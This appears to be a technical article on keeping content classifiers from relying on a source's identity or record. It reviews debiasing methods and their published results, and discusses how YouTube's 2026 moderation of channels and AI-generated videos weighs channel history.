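These benchmarks have only a few large groups, and their attributes aren't sources. Tan and colleagues tested many training methods on text, including hate speech merged from different collections, and found that removing the link between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. Either method changes the proportions in the training data, so the developer should reset the threshold afterwards on a sample with realistic proportions.

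### Which items to label next

The effective number also shows how to use a limited supply of new labels. Suppose the developer of the 1,000-video classifier can add 100 more labels and will then reweight the expanded dataset.

| The 100 new videos | Effective number afterwards |
|---|---|
| Matching, half from each kind of channel | 364 |
| Harmless, from flagged channels | 582 |
| Non-matching, half from each kind of channel | 655 |

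Adding a hundred typical videos to the original 360 barely helps, because the other two groups are the ones with too few videos. Even without reweighting, non-matching items help more than typical ones, because typical items do little to change a classifier that already relies on the source.

Random samples from many flagged channels are usually the best place to start, since these channels often contain plenty of harmless videos. Another source is items whose inherited label differs from the prediction of a model trained on individually judged items. Three teams in the hyperpartisan news competition discarded such articles. Some were probably the model's mistakes, but others must have been articles that didn't match their publisher's label, and discarding those would have strengthened the link between publisher and label. Having people read all the discarded articles would have been more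 useful.

### Stripping known cues

Removing names, logos and newsletter notices takes little effort and stops the classifier from using the most obvious cues. It rarely solves the problem, because sources leave many other cues. In the earlier model with nine publishing habits and one content feature, the habits supply 90% of the margin. Deleting three of them lowers their share only to 86%, and after deleting eight, the last one still counts as much as the content. This fits Verma's test on ISOT, where F1 stayed high even without the 1,000 strongest words.

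Removing a source cue can also create a new one. If only one channel has a logo in the corner, blurring it identifies that channel as well as the logo did. The developer should blur the same area in every video, both in training and in use.

### Rewriting items in a neutral style

Rewriting whole texts with a language model may remove writing habits that nobody has listed. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on misinformation detectors, after first using a language model to create shortcuts. For instance, the model rewrote the training texts so that false ones were mostly negative in tone and true ones mostly positive. The test data reversed this pairing, so a detector that had learned the tone would be wrong nearly every time.

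Across 16 datasets, the five trained detectors averaged between 77% and 80% accuracy under ordinary conditions. With a shortcut based on sentiment, formality or word choice, their averages fell to between 6% and 19%. Two language models not trained on the data scored between 52% and 57% with these shortcuts, but only 54% and 59% under ordinary conditions.

As a remedy, the researchers rewrote every text again before training and before use. They tried paraphrasing the texts, summarizing them, and making the cue neutral, for example by giving the texts a neutral sentiment. The table shows the average accuracy of one detector, BERT, which scored 78.1% under ordinary conditions.

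| Shortcut added | No remedy | Paraphrase | Summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3% | 38.8% | 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 14.7% | 40.0% | 34.9% |
| Formality | 8.8% | 58.6% | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| Word choice | 7.0% | 63.4% | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Author's age | 73.4% | 71.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Author's gender | 74.3% | 71.5% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

Wan and colleagues report improvements of up to 838%, but that figure is large mainly because the starting accuracy was so low. No version restored BERT's accuracy to 78.1%, and against two of the shortcuts it stayed below 50% with every version. The best version also depended on the shortcut, which a developer may not know in advance.

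In the age and gender rows, there was no strong shortcut for BERT to learn. Human raters could hardly detect the age or gender that the language model was supposed to imitate. Rewriting lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.6 to 3.8 points, probably because it changed some of the evidence.

These shortcuts were artificial, and a publisher's own habits may be harder to remove. In tests by Desai and colleagues, rewriting short stories did little to stop one model from identifying who wrote them. Rewriting can also introduce a new cue. The language model that Wan and colleagues used often refused to rewrite misinformation in the voice of a particular age or gender. If a developer left these refusals in the training data, the refusal message would predict the label.

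The loss of evidence is most serious where wording matters. A neutral version of a hateful post may lack the slur that broke the rules, and a summary of a hidden advertisement may leave out the discount code. Before training on rewritten items, the developer should have reviewers judge a sample of them without seeing the originals. If their verdicts often differ from the original labels, the rewriting has removed evidence that the classifier needs.

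## Training a model to ignore the source

A developer who can't change the training data enough can try changing how the model is trained. Some methods penalise the model during training for representing the source, and others correct it after training. Nearly all need at least some sources that have items with both labels.

### Adversarial training

A neural classifier has an encoder, which turns an item into its internal representation, and a label head, a small network that predicts the label from that representation. Adversarial training adds a source head, which predicts the source from the same representation. The source head learns to recognise the source, while the encoder learns to make it fail. Each training step goes as follows:

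1. The encoder computes a representation for each item in a batch.
2. The label head predicts the label and the source head predicts the source, which gives two losses, L_label and L_source.
3. The label head changes its weights to reduce L_label, and the source head changes its weights to reduce L_source.
4. The encoder changes its weights to reduce L_label − λ L_source, so it tries to help the label head and hinder the source head. The number λ sets how much the second aim counts.

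Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, describe the usual single-pass method for training a model to ignore the source. A gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the source head leaves the representation unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation.

Suppose raising one of the encoder's weights lowers the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the source loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 0.7, the combined rate is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.15, so training lowers the weight. If raising another weight lowers the label loss at the same rate but the source loss at a rate of only 0.1, the combined rate is −0.13, so training raises that weight.

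Baly and colleagues used this method to predict the political leaning of news articles, with a source head that predicted the outlet. The encoder had a lot of source information to remove, since BERT trained to identify the outlet was right for 80.12% of articles, compared with 10.21% for always guessing the most common of the 73 outlets.

### Triplet loss

Baly and colleagues also tried training the encoder on groups of three articles about the same topic. The first article is the anchor (a). The second (p) has the same leaning as the anchor but comes from a different outlet. The third (n) has a different leaning but comes from the anchor's outlet. If D is the distance between two representations, the loss is

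max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

If D(a, p) is 5, D(a, n) is 3 and ε is 1, the loss is 3. Training then pulls a and p, which share a leaning, together and pushes a and n, which share an outlet, apart. The loss reaches zero once D(a, p) is smaller than D(a, n) by at least ε. After this stage, Baly and colleagues trained the whole model on the leaning labels in the ordinary way, which does not discourage it from relearning the outlets.

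The method depends heavily on non-matching articles because every triplet needs at least one. If the anchor and the third article both had their outlet's usual leaning, they would have the same leaning and couldn't form a triplet. There would therefore be no triplets if every article simply inherited its outlet's label. Only 3.11% of the articles in the dataset are non-matching. If the share is the same in the 22,969 training articles, about 714 non-matching articles supplied all 35,017 triplets, and each appeared in about 49 of them on average.

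### Results on unseen outlets

Baly and colleagues tested their models on 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. For the test on unseen outlets, they removed the other 5,470 articles from those outlets and divided the remaining 61 outlets between training and validation. For the random split, they returned the 5,470 articles to the training and validation pool. Both splits used the same test articles, so the difference in results can't come from harder test articles. The table shows results for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

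| Outlets and training method | LSTM accuracy | LSTM macro F1 | BERT accuracy | BERT macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known outlets, ordinary training | 66.17% | 65.50 | 79.83% | 80.19 |
| Unseen outlets, ordinary training | 32.30% | 31.51 | 36.75% | 35.53 |
| Unseen outlets, adversarial training | 40.57% | 40.33 | 46.22% | 43.87 |
| Unseen outlets, triplet loss | 46.42% | 45.44 | 51.41% | 48.26 |

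Both methods helped on unseen outlets, and the triplet loss helped more. But always guessing the most common label would have been right 41.67% of the time. Ordinary BERT did worse than this baseline, and the best model beat the baseline by only about 10 points. Baly and colleagues trained each model once. With 12 outlets, the standard error of each accuracy could be around 8 points if errors within an outlet have a correlation of 0.3. Comparisons between models are more reliable because they all used the same articles.

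The weak baseline may also exaggerate the gain. In *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (Kamal, Hartford and colleagues, 2023), an ordinary BERT with different training settings reached 51.6% on unseen outlets, about the same as the triplet model. That paper used its own split of the data, so the test may have been easier. But RoBERTa scored 36.1% on the same split, with a macro F1 of 0.176, which is what a model gets by giving every article the same label. An ordinary model's score on unseen outlets can evidently vary a lot, so anyone testing a new method should tune the ordinary model just as carefully.

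The triplet model had probably still learned something useful. When Baly and colleagues combined each article's representation with information about its outlet's Twitter followers, accuracy was 63.12% with ordinary BERT and 72.00% with the triplet model.

Baly and colleagues didn't report scores for the adversarial and triplet models on known outlets, so their results don't show how much the methods reduced performance there, or whether they helped with articles that differ from their outlet's usual leaning.

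### Why complete removal can fail

Let s be an item's source, y its label and h its representation. If items inherit their labels from their sources, every item from a source has the same label, so y = g(s) for some function g. If h is independent of s, it is then also independent of y. An adversarial method that worked perfectly on inherited labels would therefore leave a classifier no more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

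Any useful information has to come from labels that vary within sources. In terms of mutual information, where H(y | s) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the source is known,

I(h; y) ≤ I(h; s) + H(y | s)

Removing the source makes the first term on the right zero. If the source also determines the label, as it does in ISOT, the second term is zero too. Verma argues that only different data or a different test procedure can remove ISOT's bias, not a larger model or more data of the same kind.

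Complete removal is harmful even when labels do vary. In the 1,000-video example, 90% of videos from flagged channels are violating, compared with 10% from other channels. A classifier whose decisions are independent of the channel group has to flag the same share of both groups. If it flags half, it must miss at least 40 violating videos in every 100 from flagged channels, and wrongly flag at least 40 harmless ones in every 100 from the others. Its accuracy can't exceed 60%, even if its encoder understands every video perfectly. For two groups of equal size with violation rates π₁ and π₀, the limit is

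1 − |π₁ − π₀| / 2

This falls to 50% when the source determines the label.

Making the source undetectable across all items conflicts with accuracy, because real violations are more common in some channels and an accurate classifier has to flag those channels more often. A better aim is to make the source undetectable among items with the same label. The developer can do this by training one source head on violating items and another on harmless ones. A perfect content classifier satisfies this condition, and any classifier that satisfies it has no source gap. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the label and the attribute to be hidden are associated, a score that predicts the label can't be independent of the attribute both overall and within each label.

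Hiding the source within each label also doesn't help when items inherit their labels from their channels. A model that only recognises whether a channel is flagged gives every "violating" item the same answer, so its answers don't distinguish between sources within that label, even though it relies entirely on the shortcut.

### Letting the model discard sentences

Chun and colleagues combined adversarial training with a sentence selector. The selector scores each sentence of an article for how well it predicts the article's leaning and passes only the top 40% to the leaning classifier. A source head predicts the outlet, and its reversed gradient lowers the scores of sentences that reveal the outlet. The model hides the 40% of sentences that reveal the outlet most clearly so that the source head also learns less obvious cues.

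A second version adds a penalty. If the source head can identify the outlet from the selected sentences with more than 80% confidence, training pushes the leaning prediction toward equal probabilities for left, center and right.

The table compares these models with HAN, the ordinary classifier whose encoder they use. The flip rates are averages over the nine outlets whose cue sentences Chun and colleagues inserted. The last column shows how often a new classifier could identify the outlet from the model's representation.

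| Model | Accuracy on outlet-based labels | Flip rate, whole sentences and templates | Flip rate, stylistic habits | Outlet identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 83% | 27% | 43% | 60% |
| Adversarial training alone | 62.7% | 27% | 44% | Not reported |
| Sentence selection | 67.6% | 4% | 15% | 45% |
| Sentence selection with penalty | 63% | 4% | 17% | 40% |

Sentence selection greatly reduced the flip rates. Adversarial training alone reduced accuracy by about 20 points without lowering the average flip rate. It made the model less sensitive to cues from left-leaning outlets but more sensitive to cues from centrist ones. Chun and colleagues note the exception for centrist outlets but still conclude that adversarial training stops the model from relying on the source, a conclusion these averages don't support.

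The flip test also favours a model that can discard sentences, because the test inserts exactly one. A style that runs through the whole article is harder to leave out than a newsletter notice. A new classifier could still identify the outlet 40% of the time, far more often than if it had always guessed the most common outlet.

The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret. Ordinary classifiers scored about 80% on labels inherited from each article's outlet, and Chun and colleagues attribute these high scores to source cues. But a model would also lose accuracy if it discarded legitimate evidence, which they acknowledge may have happened. Accuracy on inherited labels can't distinguish between these explanations. If 20% of articles should have a different label from their outlet's, a classifier that labeled every article correctly would score only 80%.

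| Model | Accuracy on inherited labels | Accuracy on correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the outlet's label | 100% | 80% |
| Judges every article correctly | 80% | 100% |
| Gives the outlet's label, with 20% random errors | 80% | 68% |

The second and third models have the same score on inherited labels, although one is perfect and the other is worse than the original shortcut. The difference shows up only when they are tested on articles that were judged individually.

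### What a fresh probe finds

During adversarial training, the source head's accuracy usually falls to about chance, so the encoder appears to have removed the source. Elazar and Goldberg tested this on tweets, using the author's race, gender or age in place of the source. They trained encoders to hide this attribute while predicting a tweet's sentiment or whether it had mentioned another user. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier to recover the attribute.

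In one case, where guessing would give 50%, the original source head was right 49% of the time. A new head with the same design, trained and tested on the same tweets, was right 56% of the time, and it reached 59.7% on tweets the encoder had not seen. Across the four combinations of task and group, new heads reached 56% to 63%, compared with 59% to 72% for encoders trained without an adversary. Adversarial training had therefore removed some of the information, but much less than the original head's accuracy suggested.

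A likely reason is that the encoder keeps changing while the source head is trained on its output. The head can fail because the encoder now represents the same information in a different form, which a new classifier trained afterward has time to learn.

Strengthening the adversary with larger source heads or higher values of λ helped in some cases and made things worse in others. With λ = 5, the sentiment classifier fell to chance. Using five source heads reduced what the new classifier could recover in the sentiment test from 56% to 54.8%, but with ten, the main task failed to train. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still describes adversarial removal as often incomplete and potentially unstable.

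A developer can't cite the source head's failure as evidence that the model has discarded all information about the source. Even if some remains, the label head may not use it.

### Erasing the source from a finished model

Concept erasure edits the representation after the encoder has finished training. When there are two groups of sources, LEACE, the main method in the study by He and colleagues, computes the average representation of each group, finds the direction in which the averages differ after rescaling for the spread of the data, and removes that component from every item. The two groups then have the same average, so no linear classifier fitted to those items can do better than a constant guess at identifying the group. The developer needs source labels for the items used to fit the eraser, but not for later ones.

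This guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. He and colleagues used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from representations of face photographs. Linear probes scored an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the photographs used to fit the eraser, but small neural networks averaged between 0.86 and 0.90 on new ones. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) proposes a method that also protects against nonlinear classifiers. The method still loses some useful information, though less when the original model is more capable.

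Giving both groups the same average also causes the problem described earlier, because part of the difference between them may be real content. He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so a model can easily use the tube as a shortcut.

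LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear detector of collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731. It also made collapsed lungs harder to detect in patients with a tube than in those without. A video classifier with the same problem would miss more violations in flagged channels than in others.

A version that equalises the averages separately for each diagnosis kept the AUC at 0.865. Part of its advantage could come from leaving the shortcut available, but it also did better on images without tubes (0.854 against 0.808). The two methods left almost the same amount of information about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

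The version for each diagnosis needs enough items in every combination of label and attribute. He and colleagues required at least 50 per combination, but even with about 100 in the rarest one, they could estimate the direction only roughly. On the face photographs, where most attributes were only weakly associated, this version's advantage over LEACE wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

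It makes more sense to erase one broad distinction, such as flagged versus other channels, than to erase thousands of individual sources. Separating the averages of k sources can take up to k − 1 directions, all of which linear erasure would have to remove. Many encoders produce only 768 numbers per item, so with more than 768 channels, erasure could remove everything and leave every video with the same representation.

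### Training on the worst group

Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) tries to reduce the loss of the group on which the model does worst. For a source shortcut, the groups would be combinations of source and label, such as harmless videos from flagged channels. Each group g has a loss L_g and a weight q_g. After each batch, the algorithm multiplies q_g by e^(ηL_g), where η sets how quickly the weights change, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then trains the model on the weighted sum of the losses. Reweighting uses fixed weights, whereas in group DRO a group's weight keeps rising as long as the model does badly on it.

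The method needs a source label for every training item, and it works best with a few groups of reasonable size. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks, tested it in three relevant cases.

| Task | Groups | Measure | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Combinations of toxicity and the identity mentioned | Accuracy on the worst group | 56.0% | 70.0% |
| Product reviews | 5,008 reviewers | Accuracy for the new reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 53.3% |
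| Tumour detection | Hospitals | Accuracy on a new hospital | 70.3% | 68.4% |

Group DRO helped only with the comments, where the groups the model did badly on were also in the training data. The other two tests used new reviewers and a new hospital, and doing better on the worst known source doesn't necessarily help with an unknown one. Neither of those was a test of a strong source shortcut. With thousands of reviewers, the "worst" group may also just be a reviewer with a few unusual or mislabelled reviews.

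Just Train Twice does not require source labels on every item. The developer trains a first model, gives extra weight to the items it gets wrong, and trains again (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). If the first model relies on the source, its errors will include many non-matching items. They will also include mislabeled items, and the second round will reinforce those wrong labels. If all labels were inherited from the source, the method would give extra weight to exactly the items that the first model had judged by their content.

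### Retraining the last layer

A model that relies on the source may still have good content features that its last layer underuses. Deep feature reweighting freezes the encoder and retrains only this layer on a small balanced set, for example with equal numbers of violating and harmless videos from both flagged and unflagged channels. The representation can still contain the source, but the new layer is less likely to use it because the source doesn't help predict the label in the balanced set.

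This is quick and needs source labels only for the balanced set, but it can't add content features that the encoder never learned. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that a small group may not represent the full variety of its items, and that dealing with several shortcuts divides the data into ever smaller groups. So with thousands of channels, the developer has to balance broad groups of channels and accept that the layer may still use cues specific to one channel.

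Delzer and Bender compared group DRO and last-layer retraining with methods based on explaining a model's decisions, on image datasets with very few non-matching items. The explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds altered copies of training images to break the link between the shortcut and the label, which is similar to training on source swaps.

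### Tests with hospitals as sources

Recent work on tissue images provides some of the best tests with real sources. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, and models learn these differences. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of ten large pathology models in which the hospital could be identified with 93% to 99% accuracy for nine of them. It also describes a study of 20 models in which standardising the stain colours and correcting the representations didn't eliminate the loss of performance between hospitals.

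Correcting representations after training can make a model worse. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) applied ComBat, a standard method that adjusts the average and spread of each hospital's data. A combined measure of accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of 48 configurations and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.63 percentage points.

Training the encoder further has given better results. In *Discrepancy Minimization Improves Cross-Hospital Robustness in Digital Pathology*, Vardi, Schonberger and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to make the distributions of representations from different hospitals more alike. This consistently improved performance across several models and tasks, even without data from the test hospital. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used a method related to the triplet loss to raise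 a robustness index by 0.048 to 0.366 for every model tested. The index measures how far biological features outweigh hospital features.

These studies used different data and measures, so they don't prove that further training is always better than later correction. Hospitals are also an easier case than many video channels, because one hospital usually has both healthy and diseased tissue, and the same tissue can be stained or scanned in several ways. A channel's videos may all have the same label, and its style is harder to separate from its subject.

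### Choosing a method

| Method | Items that need source labels | With thousands of sources |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | All training items | The source head has few examples of each source |
| Triplet loss | Items used in triplets | Usable, but only sources with both labels supply triplets |
| Linear erasure | Items used to fit the eraser | May erase the whole representation |
| Group DRO | All training items | Small, noisy groups can dominate |
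| Just Train Twice | Validation items only | Usable, but sensitive to wrong labels |
| Last-layer retraining | The balanced set | Needs broad groups of sources |

If every source has only one label, none of these methods can replace collecting or relabelling items. Otherwise, last-layer retraining is a sensible first choice for a classifier built on a strong pretrained model, because it takes little compute and shows whether the encoder already has useful content features. If it doesn't help enough, the triplet loss is worth trying when many sources have both labels, and group DRO is worth trying when the developer can define a few large groups. Adversarial training is harder to justify as a first choice because it is unstable and has had mixed results on news. A developer who uses it should train the model to hide the source among items with the same label.

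Developers should compare whichever method they choose with a well-tuned ordinary model and with simple subsampling. None of the news studies above reports separate scores for articles that contradict their outlet's record, so it is unclear which method would reduce the source gap most.

### Choosing a checkpoint

Training produces many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the developer has to pick one. Choosing by accuracy on known sources favors checkpoints that rely on the source. Chun and colleagues avoided this by training for a fixed 50 epochs (passes through the data) instead of stopping when accuracy levelled off. But this method doesn't show whether 50 epochs is too many or too few.

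A validation set of unseen sources is better for choosing models. In *WILDS*, models chosen this way did as well as or better on new sources than models chosen on known sources. An earlier study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on datasets with only a few, very different kinds of image.

The validation set also needs individually judged non-matching items if the developer wants to reduce errors on known sources. A simple score is the equally weighted average of the accuracies on four groups: violating items from flagged sources, harmless items from flagged sources, violating items from other sources, and harmless items from other sources. In the 1,000-video example, the source rule scores 50% and the content classifier scores 90%, whereas ordinary accuracy can't distinguish them. The developer should also check the lowest of the four accuracies, since the average can be high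 even when accuracy on one group is poor.

Small groups make this choice unreliable, as Delzer and Bender found when their validation sets contained few non-matching items. With 50 videos in a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7 percentage points, so the best of 20 similar checkpoints may have scored highest by chance. It is safer to compare a few settings chosen in advance and to keep a separate set of non-matching items for the final test.

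After choosing a model, the developer needs to train two new probes to predict the source, one on violating items and one on harmless items, and run a source-swap test. If the probes can predict the source but swapping it rarely changes the score and the source gap is small, the developer can reasonably keep the model. Removing the remaining source information could also remove useful evidence about the content without improving any decisions.

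## Deciding when the source should count, and monitoring a deployed classifier

Even if a classifier judges content well, its operator has to decide how much weight to give the source's record. If 60% of one channel's past videos broke the rules and 2% of another's did, that is evidence about the next video from each. It is hard to use this evidence without letting it replace a judgement of the content.

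### Tasks that concern the source

Some tasks require judging the source itself. Tani and Massara (2026), in *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’*, reported on accounts where actors read scripts while posing as independent political commentators. YouTube told them it had terminated 20 channels for spam: the 13 they had named and seven "related" ones. Any single video from such a channel might pass for ordinary commentary. The deception lies in who runs the channels, so a classifier that sees one video at a time would have little evidence of it.

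Repetition also can't be judged from one video. YouTube doesn't let channels earn money from content that "may feel repetitive to viewers after watching several videos in a row", so applying this rule means comparing a channel's videos. That is still different from recognising the channel's name, because the evidence comes from the videos the channel is publishing now.

### Evidence that knowing the author helps

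*Author Profiling for Hate Speech Detection* tested whether information about authors improves hate speech detection on the tweets that Waseem and Hovy collected. The researchers built a network of 1,836 authors, linking two authors if either followed the other on Twitter. An algorithm then turned each author's position in the network into a profile of 200 numbers, which contains nothing the author wrote. The table shows the results for a simple text classifier, for the profiles alone, and for both together.

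| Input | F1, all tweets (weighted average) | F1, sexist tweets | F1, racist tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 83.81 | 72.09 | 72.28 |
| Author profile | 71.26 | 70.88 | 0.61 |
| Both | 87.57 | 82.47 | 75.09 |

Always answering "neither" would give a weighted average of about 56, so the profiles contain a lot of information about the labels. Adding them to the text helped most with sexist tweets, which the researchers attribute to close connections between many of the people who posted them. It also corrected some errors on tweets that are ambiguous alone. For example, the text classifier didn't flag the tweet "Just 'her body' right?", but with the profile added it correctly labelled the tweet sexist. The people who labelled the tweets had taken the surrounding conversation into account, which the classifier didn't have, and the researchers suggest that the profile served as a substitute.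 If so, it would be better to give the classifier the conversation itself, because a profile doesn't show whether someone joined a hateful thread to agree or to object.

The measured gain may also be too high. The researchers' cross-validation kept the label proportions constant but let the same authors appear in both the training and test sets. Two users wrote most of the sexist tweets, so the profile could have helped partly by identifying those users. Splitting the data by author would show how much of the gain remains for new authors.

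Information about outlets' Twitter followers gave the triplet model of Baly and colleagues a larger gain, about 21 points on unseen outlets. But nearly every article in that dataset had its outlet's label, so knowing an outlet's leaning was nearly enough to label its articles correctly. Neither study reports whether the extra information helped or hurt on items that differ from their source's record.

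### The case against using the record

A record describes other items, so changing a harmless video may not be enough to clear it.

New creators have no record. An operator could use the records of similar creators instead, but newcomers would then be judged by other people's behavior. In the Twitter network above, a researcher who followed hateful accounts to study them might get a profile much like theirs.

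Creators also change their behaviour, but they have little reason to if their record counts against them forever. YouTube takes this into account in its penalties for individual violations. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, a first violation brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a training course.

### Combining the record with the content

An operator who decides to use the record can keep it separate from the content score and combine the two openly:

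posterior odds = source odds × content likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a video violates the rules divided by the probability that it doesn't. The likelihood ratio compares how common such content is among violating videos with how common it is among harmless ones. Suppose that 60% of a channel's videos violate the rules, and that the content of its new video is ten times as common among harmless videos as among violating ones. The ratio is then 0.1, and the calculation is:

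- source odds: 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5
- posterior odds: 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15
- probability of a violation: 0.15 / 1.15 ≈ 13%

The video passes at a threshold of 50%, despite the channel's bad record. If 95% of the channel's videos violated the rules, the source odds would be 19 and the probability of a violation would be 66%, so the classifier would flag it. The 66% may be the best estimate, but the operator could decide that no record should outweigh such strong evidence from the content. Capping the source odds at 4, which corresponds to a violation rate of 80%, would lower the probability to 29%. For a channel with no record, the operator can use the platform's overall violation rate.

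Most classifiers give a probability instead of a likelihood ratio. To get the ratio, the developer converts the probability to odds and divides by the odds of a violation in the training data. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 20% of the videos given a probability of 20% contain violations.

### Counting the source twice

The formula goes wrong if the content classifier has secretly learned to recognise the source. Suppose that 10% of all videos on the platform violate the rules, and that the classifier has fully absorbed the channel's 60% record. Its content ratio then includes the evidence from the source as well:

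- overall odds: 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.111
- evidence from the source: 1.5 / 0.111 = 13.5
- contaminated content ratio: 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35
- posterior odds: 1.5 × 1.35 = 2.025
- probability of a violation: 2.025 / 3.025 ≈ 67%

The harmless-looking video now gets flagged. The classifier's own estimate was fine, since 0.111 × 1.35 gives odds of 0.15 and a probability of 13%. The error comes from adding the record to a score that already included it. A language model used as the content judge can cause the same error, because it may use what it already knows about a source's reputation.

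The developer should therefore run a source-swap test on the content score before combining it with the source. The formula assumes that, among videos with the same true label, the content score is unrelated to the source. A developer can train for this by hiding the source separately among violating and harmless items. The assumption may still fail if the meaning of the content depends on the channel. For example, vocabulary about herbal cures might be weaker evidence of a violation on a cookery channel than on one that sells supplements. As a final check, the developer can take videos from flagged channels to which the combined system gave about a 13% chance of violating, and see whether about 13% of them are.

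### Letting the record decide what people review

The record can also help without deciding the outcome. In the opening example of 1,000 videos, the source rule and the content classifier are each 90% accurate. They agree on 820 videos and are right about 98.8% of those. They disagree on the other 180, where each is right half the time. If reviewers judged those 180 videos correctly, errors would fall from 100 to 10.

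This arrangement still treats the two groups of channels differently. The content classifier wrongly flags 10% of harmless videos in both groups. A reviewer clears these videos in the trusted channels, where a flag conflicts with the channel's good record, but nobody checks them in the flagged channels, where a flag is consistent with the bad record. The source gap is therefore 10 percentage points, although the content classifier alone had none. A platform with the capacity for more review should also check some of the videos that the content classifier flags in channels with a bad record.

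### When an account changes hands

A source's record is useful only while the same people run the source. In *Chameleon Channels*, Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025) followed 4,641 YouTube channels advertised for sale on Fameswap, an online marketplace for social media accounts. They checked each channel about every three days from October 2024 to March 2025. YouTube gives every channel a permanent ID, so they could still identify a channel after it had changed its name and all its content.

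They counted a channel as repurposed if its new handle and title had no visible connection to the old ones, and its description didn't refer to its old identity. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to apply this definition and found 1,084 repurposed channels. Of these, 404 (37%) then showed potentially problematic content.

The 37% is based on the channels' topics and isn't a rate of rule-breaking. GPT-4o assigned the topics, which include politics, news and religion, from each channel's description and the titles and descriptions of its videos. Cuevas and colleagues didn't check whether any of this content was false. Politics was about as common in the repurposed channels (21%) as in a random sample of other channels (19%). Cryptocurrency was much more common, at 11% compared with 1.4%, so the evidence of a harmful change is stronger for cryptocurrency. Few sales are public, so the researchers inferred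 most of them from the channels' changes of identity.

The other findings matter more to anyone who relies on a channel's record, because they show that a buyer can acquire both an audience and a clean record. A channel's category before the sale had little to do with the kind of problematic content it posted later. Repurposed channels gained subscribers on average after the change, and they disappeared from YouTube no more often than channels still waiting for a buyer.

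A channel's lifetime violation rate changes slowly after the channel is sold. Suppose a channel has 500 videos, five of them violating, and a new owner adds 20, of which 15 are violating. The lifetime rate is then 20 out of 520, or 3.8%, while the rate under the new owner is 75%. If the next video's content is five times as common among violating videos as among non-violating ones, the formula gives a 17% probability of violation with the lifetime rate and 94% with the recent one. The lifetime rate can also overstate the risk, when an honest buyer takes over a channel with a bad record.

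### YouTube's enforcement in 2026

YouTube's recent campaign against "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content, shows why it matters whether a penalty applies to a video or to a channel. In June 2026, YouTube said that its rule against "inauthentic content" applied to "your channel as a whole". In July, it divided the rule into three categories. *YouTube Cracks Down on ‘Off-Putting Content’ and AI Slop* (Dellinger, 2026) describes these as generic and repetitive videos, off-putting or emotionally manipulative ones, and AI personas. Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026) explains that only the wording changed and that channels still lose their income for violations.

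Judging the whole channel makes sense when the problem is repetition. It makes less sense for AI personas, such as an AI "doctor" giving health advice, because a reviewer can recognise one from a single video, and a channel-wide penalty also covers any harmless videos. YouTube acknowledges that its reviewers can't check every video and may focus on a channel's main theme and its newest or most viewed videos. These are reasonable places to look for a problem, but they aren't a random sample, so reviewers can't use them to estimate what share of the channel's videos break the rules.

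The Next Web's *YouTube’s AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* reports that the campaign has hurt people who make their own videos without appearing on camera. It attributes this to an algorithm that treats the absence of a human face as a sign of AI, but YouTube has not confirmed that explanation. If it is right, the classifier relies on a channel's format instead of how the channel makes its videos.

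The best-documented error concerns Kurzgesagt, a channel that has published animated science videos since 2013. Kotzer (2026) reports in *YouTube Mistakes Popular Science Channel For AI Slop* that the channel noticed strange changes in its viewing figures and asked YouTube about them. On July 31 Kurzgesagt announced that YouTube's automatic tools had wrongly identified its videos as AI slop, and that it hoped the bug was fixed. YouTube's account is known only through this announcement.

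The case doesn't prove that the classifier had a source shortcut. Kotzer points out that Kurzgesagt's flat, minimalist drawing style has become very common, including in AI output, so a classifier could have made this mistake from the images alone. A classifier that relied on channels' records would also normally favor a channel with a long, good one. Outsiders can't settle the question because YouTube doesn't publish what its systems use as input. Fortune (2026) quotes an annual letter in which YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote that the company was building on its systems against spam and clickbait. Spam detection can legitimately use an account's history, so any operator who adapts such a system to judge individual videos should check whether that history is still among the inputs.

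YouTube's automatic AI labels have milder consequences. Since May 2026, YouTube has labelled individual videos when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator didn't declare. According to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, creators can usually correct the label, and the label alone doesn't affect a video's recommendations or earnings.

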